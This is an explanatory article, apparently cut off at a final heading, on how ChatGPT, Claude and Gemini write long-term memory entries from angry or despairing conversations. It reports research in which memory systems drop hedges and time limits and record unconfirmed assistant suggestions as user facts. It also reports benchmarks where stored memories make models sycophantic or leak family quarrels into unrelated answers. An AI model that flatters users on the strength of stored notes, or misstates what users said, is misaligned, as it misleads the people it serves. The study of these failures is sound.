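# What AI assistants should write to long-term memory during emotionally charged conversations

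## How assistants keep information between conversations

Memory in an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is the set of features that carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the assistant can suggest recipes without meat in May. Most of the information saved is mundane, such as jobs, projects, diets and trips. But people also turn to assistants when they are furious with a relative or in despair about themselves, and the same software still selects details to save. Someone who types "I'm done with my sister" at midnight may mean it permanently or only for that night. Judging what an assistant should save from such a conversation requires some knowledge of how it writes to memory.

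An assistant's language model retains nothing from a chat after it ends. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. Within a chat, the model can refer to earlier messages only because software gives it the conversation so far at every turn. A new chat starts without that text. For something from a chat in March to affect an answer in May, it has to be stored as text, and software has to give the model that text.

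*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse remembered information, represents the user's memory as a set of short statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. When the user asks a new question q, the assistant builds a prompt p = [M ∥ q], where the double bar means that the two texts are joined. The model then draws its answer y from a probability distribution that depends on p, written y ~ f(· | p). The statements normally sit in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In the benchmark's examples, M holds between 4 and 16 statements, about ten on average.

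The formula does not include how old a statement is, how upset the user was when she made it, or whether she took it back an hour later. The model receives this information only if it is in the wording of the statement.

A memory entry is a piece of text about the user that the assistant stores and can use in later conversations. Writing to memory means creating or changing an entry, and reading from memory means including an entry in the input when the model answers later.

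### From a sentence to a prompt

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that introduced ChatGPT's current memory system, gives an example of the simplest kind of write, in which the user says "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." The software takes six steps between that request and a later answer, though some products combine several of them.

The software first uses a rule or a model to select what to keep from a chat, which may run to thousands of words. The word "remember" makes the choice easy, but most of what people say about themselves comes without such a cue. The software then condenses the selected passage into a short statement, such as "The user is traveling to Singapore in July". Condensing can change the meaning. "I might go to Singapore in July if work pays" could produce the same note if the software leaves out the "might" and the condition. A one-line note also has no obvious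 place for the user's tone.

The software then stores the statement in a list, a file or a running profile, separate from the chat transcript. The help pages *Memory in ChatGPT* (OpenAI) and *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* (Anthropic) explain that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete an entry that came from it.

The assistant then merges new entries with older ones. A new job should replace the old one, and by August the Singapore entry should say that the user went there in July. Repeated merging is risky because each pass rewrites an earlier rewrite and moves further from the user's actual words. Arize, a software vendor, describes experiments in which a model repeatedly condensed its experience of tasks into reusable lessons. Without any memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles tested from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. Its accuracy on the same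 puzzles was 54% when it used memories repeatedly consolidated from them, even though the correct solutions were available during consolidation. On a simulated shopping task, the score fell from 0.64 with eight examples to 0.20 with 128. Those memories held lessons about puzzles and shopping, so the size of the drop does not carry over to notes about a person, but the experiments show that rewriting can spoil correct material.

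The last two operations, retrieving and inserting, are part of reading memory. In the simplest design, which Pulipaka and colleagues use as their model, the software retrieves every entry and inserts it into every new chat, so an entry about a sister is in the prompt even when the user asks about a spreadsheet. ChatGPT is now more selective. OpenAI says it looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response.

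Assistants can also draw on old transcripts directly, without a memory entry. ChatGPT can use past chats as a source. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats when the user asks, using retrieval-augmented generation, which finds passages that match a query and adds them to the prompt. A sentence that the assistant never saved as an entry may therefore still resurface. A policy for writing entries covers only the condensed versions of what was said, but these are more likely than the transcripts to have lost their context.

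### When the writing happens

The system can write a memory entry during a chat, when the chat ends, or later through background synthesis, which rereads past chats and rewrites the assistant's description of the user. How much text the system has to work from depends on when it writes the entry.

| Moment of writing | Text to work from | Entry takes effect | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During the chat | The conversation so far | In the next conversation | ChatGPT's saved memories; Claude since August 2026 |
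| When the chat ends | One whole conversation | Once the summary is ready | Chat summaries in Claude's older version |
| Background synthesis | Many conversations | After the next run | ChatGPT's "dreaming"; the daily synthesis in Claude's older version |

When an assistant writes to memory hardly matters if the user is planning a trip to Singapore, but it matters a good deal in a heated conversation, where the user is angry, distressed or despairing enough that they might not stand by their words once calm. A system that writes during the chat may record what the user said at their most upset, and if they soften twenty messages later, only a second write can correct the first. A system that writes at the end can take the softening into account, provided it happened before the user closed the window.

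Background synthesis can compare the midnight chat with one from the following week in which the user mentions that her sister is coming to dinner. But this works only if she mentions the dinner, and the assistant can't ask her about her sister while the synthesis runs. If she never brings the subject up again, the record looks the same whether or not the sisters made up.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

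ChatGPT has moved from writing memories during the chat towards synthesizing them in the background. When OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI now compares the result to dealing with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated. The reliance on strong cues probably kept some of what users said in heated conversations out of memory, since few people ask an assistant to remember a quarrel while they are having it.

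In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through the chat history and curates memories from it, including things the user mentioned in passing and never asked ChatGPT to keep. For a year, dreaming supplemented saved memories. OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version, Dreaming V3, on 4 June 2026, the day Engadget published *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026).

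The new system replaces the bullet list of facts with a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The profile users see is a high-level view, and memory can also draw on material outside it, including files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which lets it extend the system to them. The way the system writes entries will affect hundreds of millions of people.

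The older version of memory in Anthropic's assistant Claude, which some business customers still have, combines summaries of a user's conversations into a single synthesis. The software updates it every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project, a workspace with its own separate memory. *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026) reported the replacement of this version on 25 August 2026. Claude now adds topics to memory as the user chats and keeps them in short files. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (Anthropic) gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the change once, without saying "remember this", and the next conversation uses the new date. By default, the system leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religious beliefs.

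The scope of Claude's memory has also changed. Anthropic describes the older version as focused on work, covering the user's role, projects, working style and technical preferences. Its description of the current version adds "the people and places in your work and life", which could include a user's sister. The current version also shares one memory between chat and Cowork (the mode in which Claude carries out longer tasks) when Cowork runs in the cloud. An entry from a late-night chat is then available when the user has Claude draft an update for her manager.

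Within three months in the summer of 2026, one leading product came to rely more on background synthesis and another moved away from it, so the best time to write to memory is evidently not settled.

Google's Gemini does much of its condensing when it reads stored information, but it also keeps some entries in the ordinary way. Users can ask it to save things, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini remember key details and preferences from earlier chats.

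Personal Intelligence, a beta feature that Google launched in January 2026, connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos and other Google apps. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed this limit by orders of magnitude. So when the user asks a question, Gemini searches their data and condenses what it finds to fit the limit, a technique Google calls context packing. Gemini therefore has to work out again for each answer what a year-old message implies about the user.

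Google acknowledges that Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, label a sibling as a friend, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said she doesn't usually eat steak. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) warns that Gemini can also struggle with timing and nuance, particularly when relationships change, as in a divorce. It may also infer from hundreds of golf-course photos that a parent loves golf, when the parent goes there out of love for a son. In the divorce case, the system misses a real and lasting change. A heated conversation can lead to the opposite error, in which the system records a change that never happened.

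In November 2026, Google introduced a page that shows users what Gemini remembers about them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Its categories include important relationships, according to *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (Emirates 24|7, 2026).

### What counts as good memory

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, so that users don't have to repeat themselves; follows preferences and constraints, such as a vegetarian diet; and stays current as time passes. To test whether memory carries context forward, OpenAI gives the model a prompt that requires a fact about the user and rewards an answer that uses the fact correctly. For example, the prompt might ask which flash equipment fits "my underwater photography setup".

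The Decoder reports that the 2024 system recalled facts correctly 41.5% of the time, the 2025 system 67.9% and the 2026 system 82.8%. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These are large gains, but the 2026 system still gets about one recall question in six and one time-sensitive question in four wrong.

The scores are direct evidence only of how well ChatGPT uses what it has kept. A system can do well on the published criteria even when it has kept something it shouldn't have. For example, it might save "The user has cut off her sister" after one bad night in May, then leave the sister out when the user asks for help in June with the guest list for a family party. That answer would meet the criteria because it carries context forward and respects what looks like a preference.

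The criterion of staying current is closer to the problem, but OpenAI illustrates it with trips and dates. In one example, a user plans a birthday party for next Saturday, and the plan is out of date by Sunday. In another, a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, and ChatGPT still suggests restaurants there after the user has flown home. Checking the date does much to correct entries like these, but anger has no set end date. It is a passing state, meaning a feeling, judgement or wish that holds now and may be gone in hours or days. The entries worth having are mostly lasting facts, meaning things about the user that will probably still be true in later conversations. Users often express passing states and lasting facts in the same grammatical form.

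OpenAI lists "don't bring up Stan again" alongside "I'm vegetarian" as examples of preferences ChatGPT should respect from then on. Stan might be a former husband, a friend who died, or a colleague who was unbearable that day, so the same sentence could call for an entry that lasts a few days or the rest of the user's life. The memory's designers have to decide which sentences from a heated conversation should be available a month later, and in what form.

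## How an angry or despairing remark becomes a stored fact

Suppose a user quarrels with her visiting sister and opens a chat with her assistant at 1 a.m. Her messages include the six sentences below. The third column shows entries that a careless summarizer could write from them.

| | What the user wrote | Careless entry | What the entry leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | "My sister is poison and I'm done with her for good" | User is estranged from sister | She wrote it once, just after a quarrel |
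| (b) | "She's staying here until Friday" | User lives with sister | Friday |
| (c) | "Never mention her again" | User does not want sister mentioned | The quarrel behind the request |
| (d) | "I ruin everything I touch" | User has low self-worth | These are her own words about herself on one bad night |
| (e) | "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" | User is leaving her job | She hasn't resigned |
| (f) | "I don't see the point of going on" | User suffers from depression | Nobody has made a diagnosis |

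If the user feels differently by the weekend, most of these are false lasting entries, meaning they present a passing state as a lasting fact. Someone who saw only the list might not notice, because each entry has some basis in what she typed. Entry (b) has much the same problem, but with a visit. Sentence (f) may also be a sign of danger, and it needs a careful reply in the conversation itself, whatever goes into memory.

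Sentence (b) is the best evidence in the chat about sentence (a), because people who have permanently cut off a sister don't usually let her stay in their spare room until Friday. A model with the whole conversation could use that evidence, but one with only the six notes has "estranged from" next to "lives with" and has to guess at the relationship.

Nobody appears to have tracked angry or despairing remarks from the chat into memory and then asked the user a week later which were still true. The evidence comes from tests of individual steps in this process, mostly on less emotional material.

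### Strong feeling counts as importance

The summarizer keeps only a few lines of a late-night chat. Sentence (c) can easily be one of them because it is an instruction, like OpenAI's example "don't bring up Stan again". The other sentences must seem important enough to keep, and many memory designs measure importance partly by emotion.

The practice goes back at least to *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a simulation whose characters each ran on a language model and kept a log of what they observed. The software had the model rate each observation for "poignancy", from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up or a college acceptance). When a character needed to remember something, the software ranked the log by

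score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance,

where importance is the poignancy rating and relevance measures similarity to the matter at hand. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

On that scale, "She's staying here until Friday" might get a 2 or a 3, and "I'm done with her for good" might get close to the 10 for a break-up. The scale suits events such as break-ups, but the second remark only announces a break, and rating its poignancy doesn't distinguish the announcement from an actual break.

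In Generative Agents the log kept every observation, however low its rating. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2024), in *Should RAG Chatbots Forget Unimportant Conversations?*, used emotion to decide what to delete. Their chatbot memory, LUFY, keeps roughly the top tenth of past exchanges. It gives each exchange a strength S and lets its importance decay with the time Δt since the chatbot last retrieved it:

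S ≈ 2.76A − 0.28P + 0.44L + 1.02R, importance = e^(−Δt/S)

A is emotional arousal, the intensity of feeling in the user's words. P is how unpredictable the wording is, L is a language model's estimate of importance, and R counts how often the exchange has come up as the most relevant memory. A fifth term has almost no weight. One point of arousal counts as much as six points of the model's importance estimate.

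For example, suppose the chatbot hasn't yet retrieved either of two exchanges, and both have P at 2.1 and L at 1.4. If the heated one has an arousal of 3.5 and the calm one an arousal of 1, their strengths are about 9.7 and 2.8. After five units of time, the heated exchange still has an importance of 0.60, while the calm one has dropped to 0.17 and is much more likely to fall outside the top tenth. Each time the heated exchange comes up as the most relevant memory, its strength rises by 1.02.

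This design has decent support. People remember emotional events better than dull ones, and Sumida and colleagues fitted the arousal weight to real conversations in which annotators had marked about a tenth of the exchanges as important. They then had 17 people talk to three chatbots over four days. Raters gave LUFY 4.05 out of 5 for personalization, against 3.83 for a chatbot that kept everything. But the raters were judging the quality of the conversation. To test recall, participants wrote questions with answers that wouldn't change, such as where their home town is. The researchers didn't check whether an emotional remark from the first day was still true on the fourth.

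Some current systems also use emotion to select memories. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) describes an engine that decides whether to store a user's emotional state in long-term memory by its salience, how often it recurs, its importance in context and its relevance to decisions. The design aims to keep out passing observations, and the recurrence test should help, but after a single terrible night the salience test favors storage. *PsychoAgent* (2026) adds a salience stage when the system chooses which memories to use, on the grounds that matching by topic can't distinguish an ordinary event from one that involves unresolved feeling.

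*Learning What to Remember* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model rate each remark's long-term importance from 1 to 10, with asking out a crush as an example of an 8. A separate prompt labels the remark "stable" or "temporary", with current emotions and unfulfilled intentions counted as temporary. "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" could therefore score high on importance and still be labeled temporary, which seems right.

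All of these are research designs or technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe a score for emotion in their public accounts of their memory features, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini favours heated remarks in this way. A language model asked to pick out what matters about a user might favour them even without a scoring formula.

### Losing the time, the doubt and the speaker

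The summarizer then rewrites the sentence it has picked, usually in the third person and the present tense. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects information about time. The study used pairs of statements that differ only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" (an invented company) and "I work at Corvida". The -ing form hints that the job may be temporary. Three models wrote a memory note from each statement. In 210 of 381 pairs, the note changed the -ing form to the plain present and left the matching plain statement as it was, and the reverse never happened.

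The same one-way loss appeared in all 11 models tested and in three memory systems that developers can install, mem0, Graphiti and Letta. Graphiti turned 47 of the 95 -ing statements it stored into plain ones. In 40 of those cases, the note matched its note from the plain statement character for character, so a model that reads it later cannot tell which statement it came from.

Phrases that limit a statement in time also disappeared. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash writing its notes, mem0 dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104. It usually left a date, but a date shows how old a statement is, not how long the user expected it to last. In statements from existing collections of conversations, some of them real chats, verbs of the form "have been doing", as in "I've been fighting with my sister", lost that form in about half the cases.

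This research suggests that memory systems would handle sentence (b) fairly well. All three systems tested kept an explicit end date, and models that read the notes after that date nearly always treated the fact as unknown. A summarizer would probably keep "until Friday", though it might well have dropped "for now". But angry people don't say when their anger will end, and sentence (a) contains "for good" instead of an end date.

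This is direct evidence that writing a note removes signs that something is temporary, but it is indirect evidence about heated conversations, because the test statements are about jobs, cars and a borrowed cello. Panthi and colleagues also point out that "The user works at Corvida" is true when the system writes it. An entry that wrongly presents a temporary situation as lasting may be false from the start. For example, "User is estranged from sister" already overstates what happened if the system writes it at 1 a.m. on the night of the quarrel.

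Doubt disappears in a similar way. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested what memory products do with a casual, second-hand remark about a colleague's promotion. In all five phrasings tried, two products that condense what they store turned the remark into a confident, dated statement that the colleague was an administrator. A store that kept the original words preserved the doubt. Kwon then ran mem0 with four different language models, and each removed the hedge in at least four cases out of five. This suggests that if a user wrote "I think I might be done with her", the stored version could lose "I think" and "might".

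A memory entry can also omit who said something. If "User called her sister poison during a quarrel" is stored as "User's sister is toxic", the user's remark becomes a claim about the sister, who wasn't there to give her side. An entry may even come from the assistant's words rather than the user's. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of two agents with long-term memory. Of the proposals they stored that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared in memory as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In the example, the assistant might suggest at 1:10 a.m. that some distance from the sister could help. Even if the user doesn't reply to the suggestion and talks about her job instead, the entry could become "User is taking distance from her sister".

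*Voice Agents* (2026) calls it provenance loss when summarizing obscures a statement's source, its time or a later correction. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the storage format. Most systems store memories as plain text, with no structure to separate what the user said from what the model inferred, so a later model has to work this out from the wording. The wording of the entries in the table would give it little evidence.

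### From a feeling to a trait

The entry "User has low self-worth" does more than omit the date. The user made a claim about what she does ("I ruin everything I touch"), and the entry turns it into a trait she has. This is easy to do in English because "has low self-worth" doesn't need the time and occasion that "felt worthless after a quarrel" does, and it sounds more professional.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes two memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. One begins "User has been feeling lonely at times", which presents the loneliness as recent and occasional. The other records, with no such limits, that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". That may be accurate, but the entry would read the same whether the user had described a lifelong pattern or panicked the night before an interview.

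Personality psychology gives a reason to distrust the step from a single remark to a stored trait. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a design for agents that model a person, builds on work by the psychologist William Fleeson, who treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. On this view, a generally confident person still feels worthless for some hours, and how often that happens is part of the trait. One observation is weak evidence of where the centre of a wide distribution lies. The 1 a.m. chat isn't a random observation either, because the user opened it when she was upset. If she talks to the assistant about herself mainly on bad nights, even ten such conversations will give too negative a picture. The design therefore keeps fluctuations in a separate record of states and reviews persistent changes before adding them to its lasting beliefs about the person.

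Other systems infer traits from remarks more quickly. *PersonaVLM* (2026) has its model rate the user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five personality traits at the end of a turn, based on the current message and its context. The system keeps a personality profile and includes it in the prompt when generating replies. The effect of "I ruin everything I touch" on that profile depends on how the system combines new scores with old ones, but the scale has no way to show that a score may reflect only the user's mood that night.

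### What ChatGPT had stored

Dash and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about memory entries in a real product. They studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested copies of their data under European data protection law and donated their chats. When ChatGPT wrote an entry during a chat, it used an internal tool called "bio", which left a trace in the file. From these traces the researchers recovered 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the 80 users.

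They then searched the user messages for wording such as "remember", "note that" or "save". Only 84 of the 2,050 entries followed such a request, so ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unasked. The paper lists only English search terms, and almost half of the 65 people mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But the figure is probably not far off. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella's quick analysis of 12,112 entries from 766 users, puts the share at 99.4%. ChatGPT could therefore save an entry about the user in the example without being asked.

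Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label 2,050 entries for seven kinds of mental state, and 52% contained at least one. Of those, 73% contained a desire (about 780 entries), 16% an intention, 14% an emotion (about 150 entries) and 11% a belief, with smaller shares for the other three. An entry could have several labels.

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting content, which they note fits OpenAI's stated policy. They class desires, intentions, beliefs and knowledge as relatively lasting, and emotions and perceptions as fleeting. They reason, sensibly, that an advertiser can manage with a person's broad interests, but an assistant that works with someone for months needs to know that person's goals.

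However, the conclusion depends entirely on the classes, and the example conversation shows that they are a poor guide to how long a state lasts. The labelling instructions define a desire as anything about what a person "wants, wishes, or prefers", or about their goals, with no mention of time. "User wants to cut off her sister" is therefore a desire and counts as durable. So does "User is committed to quitting her job tomorrow", which is an intention, and "User believes she ruins everything", which is a belief because the definition covers how people see themselves. Of the obvious ways to record that night, only "User is furious with her sister" would count as fleeting, and it is the least misleading of the four. A system could do very well on this measure by rewriting every outburst as a wish.

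*Learning What to Remember* puts unfulfilled intentions in its temporary class, so two papers from the same year sort the same kind of statement in opposite ways. One real entry that Dash and colleagues list under desires reads "The user has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life." The user could have said this after years of deciding or during one bad evening.

The figures show that most of what ChatGPT stored was not labelled as a mood. They can't show how many of the roughly 780 desires lasted beyond the week, because nobody followed up with the participants. Many were probably harmless. Garimella found that about 65% of entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But 703 of the 12,112 entries contained identifying information about other people, including the behaviour of ex-partners, and one recorded a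 user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. Entries like (a) and (d) would fit among these.

The data also predate OpenAI's redesign of June 2026. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the full collection, which runs from December 2022 to January 2026. The bio traces show only what ChatGPT wrote during a chat, so they omit anything the earlier version of dreaming added in the background. The study shows what kinds of things an assistant wrote about people without being asked, but it does not measure false lasting entries.

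### Accurate quotation, false entry

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how faithful each entry was to the conversations, from 1 (unsupported) to 5 (directly stated). With the user's full history available, 77% of entries scored 4 or 5, another 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% had weak or no support. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT wrote after someone asked for bands like Nirvana.

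Those are good results, but this kind of check would pass most entries that wrongly record a passing remark as a lasting fact. The entry "User is done with her sister for good" would earn a 5 because it repeats what the user typed, even if it is no longer true a week later.

The researchers also measured how much of an entry's wording appears in earlier text. This measurement is relevant to the last step of the mechanism, in which an entry is used to write later ones.

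| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found there |
| --- | --- |
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier entries from the conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus entries from all past conversations | 84% |

The share rises by 14 points when the comparison includes entries from past conversations. Dash and colleagues suggest that old entries may influence new ones. If so, the entry "User is estranged from sister" could lead an assistant to write "User has no close family" after a later chat about a lonely Christmas, even though the user never said it.

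The figures are weaker support for this than they look. A longer text will contain more of any entry's words by chance. Entries also share a style, with openings such as "User is" and "User wants" that people rarely type about themselves, so adding entries to the comparison was bound to raise the overlap. A user who complains about her sister in March and again in May will produce two similar entries even if the first didn't affect the second. A proper test would be to plant an entry and check whether later ones change.

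Some designs deliberately reuse old entries. The characters in *Generative Agents* periodically reviewed recent memories, drew more general conclusions and wrote these into the same log, where the next review could use them. In the example, (a) and (d) might combine into "User struggles to maintain relationships". Rolling summaries have a related problem, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls summarization drift. In its example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week the original history has been compressed at least three times. If any round of compression drops the words "at 1 a.m., after a quarrel", later rounds can't restore them from the summary alone.

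A wrong entry would do less harm if the system corrected it when the user's later words contradicted it. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on long invented conversations full of emotional events. When deciding whether an emotional memory needed an update, the systems were right between 1% and 26% of the time. The best of them scored 0.28 out of 1 at detecting conflicts between new remarks and stored memories. The underlying language model scored 0.91 on the same task when given the entire conversation, and 0.30 with no memory at all.

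The exact scores call for some caution because a language model did the grading, and human graders gave the memory systems between 0.41 and 0.47 for conflicts. The model also scored only 0.27 when the researchers gave it the right evidence, so the test may measure something besides the ability to spot contradictions. Still, the gap between the scores for reading the conversation and for reading the notes is large, and it fits what happens to sentences (a) and (b) when a summarizer separates them. If the only later sign of a reconciliation is a remark about the sister coming to dinner, the system has to recognize that remark as a reason to doubt the word "estranged".

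## What a wrong entry does to later answers

Suppose the entry "User is estranged from sister" is still in memory in September, although the sisters made up within a week of their quarrel. The user asks her assistant to write short personal notes to go with invitations to a family wedding, one each for her parents, her sister and her two aunts.

Without the entry, the model would write the sister a warm note like everyone else's. If the entry is in the prompt, the model might instead write "I know things have been difficult between us, but I hope you'll come." If the user sends the notes without reading them closely, her sister gets a reminder of a quarrel they had both dropped. The model might also suggest leaving the sister out, or ask whether the user feels ready to see her.

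The example is invented, and nobody seems to have run it as an experiment. But five studies test how stored information about a user changes a model's answers. Two put ready-made memories or profiles directly into the prompt. The other three derive memories from conversations, but none was designed to study heated ones. The studies show how an entry can affect an answer, but not how often a heated conversation produces a harmful entry.

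### Old feelings in unrelated answers

*PersistBench* measures two kinds of failure, one of which is cross-domain leakage. Pulipaka and colleagues assign every memory and every question to a domain, such as work, health or romantic relationships. Leakage occurs when a memory from one domain inappropriately influences the answer to a question from another, even though the model doesn't need that memory to answer correctly. For example, a user asks for an update for her manager, and the draft blames a delay on family trouble. Using her vegetarian diet to plan a work lunch isn't leakage, because the diet is relevant there.

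Memory-induced sycophancy means agreeing with the user because of what is in memory. Questions that test for it require a neutral answer, and the model fails if it defers to a stored belief, reinforces it or otherwise takes the user's side.

The benchmark has 200 questions on leakage, 200 on sycophancy, and 100 that need the memories for a good answer. The researchers had a model write sets of memories, each with a matching question. An automated search then varied these and favoured the ones that most reliably made three target models fail. Human reviewers removed implausible cases. Each of 18 models answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and a judge model scored the answers. The headline figures count a question as failed if any of its three answers fails, which gives a median failure rate of 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy.

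| Model | Leakage: one try | Leakage: any of three | Sycophancy: one try | Sycophancy: any of three | Fails to use helpful memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 40% | 68.5% | 83.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 63% | 82% | 55% |
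| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 76% | 91% | 96% | 100% | 12% |

Because the search favoured questions that models fail, the table doesn't show how often an ordinary answer goes wrong. The control experiments give better evidence about cause. When the researchers swapped in memories from a different, randomly chosen case, sycophancy fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. So the content of the memories accounts for most of the failures. With no memories, models still failed about 30% of the time. Some of that may be coincidence, since the judge could see the memories even when the model couldn't.

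Pulipaka and colleagues observed that highly personal or emotionally charged memories leaked more often than neutral facts, and that family disputes often surfaced in professional advice. In one of their cases, the memories record that the user's partner ended the relationship with the words "I just need some space to figure things out". The user then asks about a friend who has become distant and said the same thing. Models treated the friend's distance as final, as the break-up had been.

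The problem with the wedding notes is that the memory entry is false, not that it's irrelevant. The user's relationship with her sister is relevant to a note addressed to that sister, so the stiff draft wouldn't count as leakage, and a filter that removes irrelevant memories would let the entry through.

### Taking the user's side

Now suppose the user asks whether she would be wrong to leave her sister off the guest list. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested questions like this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten everyday personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't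 even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

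Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in 30% of answers without a profile and in roughly 75% with one. For three of the models, the condensed profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalize. For the two models where the researchers could check, the increase didn't depend on how accurately the model had read the student's personality. An accurate profile may therefore make a model just as agreeable as a false one, but a false profile also adds false information that the model can agree with.

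Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial assistants. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer by using the hosted versions of Mem0 and two similar memory systems, MemOS and Zep. One language model played a user with a mistaken view, another played the assistant, and the memory system stored notes on their chat. In a new conversation, a model answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the wrong option favoured by the user's view, using only questions it got right without any context.

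On 200 moral dilemmas with broad agreement about the right answer, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier chat. With notes on that chat instead, it switched 41.2% of the time using Mem0, 34.3% using MemOS and 18.1% using Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole chat and 40.2% with Mem0's notes. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 never switched more than 3.7% of the time. The question of whether to invite a sister is much more like the moral dilemmas than the science and medical questions.

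This seems to happen partly because the notes leave out the assistant's side of the conversation. On the moral questions, Mem0 stored little more than one short memory per chat, and the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). With Zep, which appears to keep more of the assistant's replies, arguing back lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the assistant had told a user at 1 a.m. that she might see things differently after some sleep, notes like Mem0's could easily omit that.

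The way past conversations are presented to the model also affects sycophancy. On the moral dilemmas, sycophancy was 12.6% when the model got the full text of the chat with a minimal prompt, and 21.4% when the prompt introduced the same text as memories. With extracted notes in place of the full text, the figures were 27.7% and 31.2%. Condensing the chat and labelling the result as memory both seem to increase sycophancy, which may explain why the students' profiles had such a large effect.

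People also act on what a model tells them, and some of those decisions, such as leaving a sister out of a wedding, are hard to reverse. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomized trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a model's advice after one 20-minute session, even when they could not easily undo the decision.

It is unclear from the results for OpenAI's models whether the problem is going away. GPT-5.1 did not become more sycophantic with the students' profiles, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in *PersistBench* for both leakage and sycophancy, but GPT-5.2 also switched its answer on 41.2% of the moral dilemmas. The newest models across the five studies include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models that none of the studies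 covers.

### When the user changes her mind

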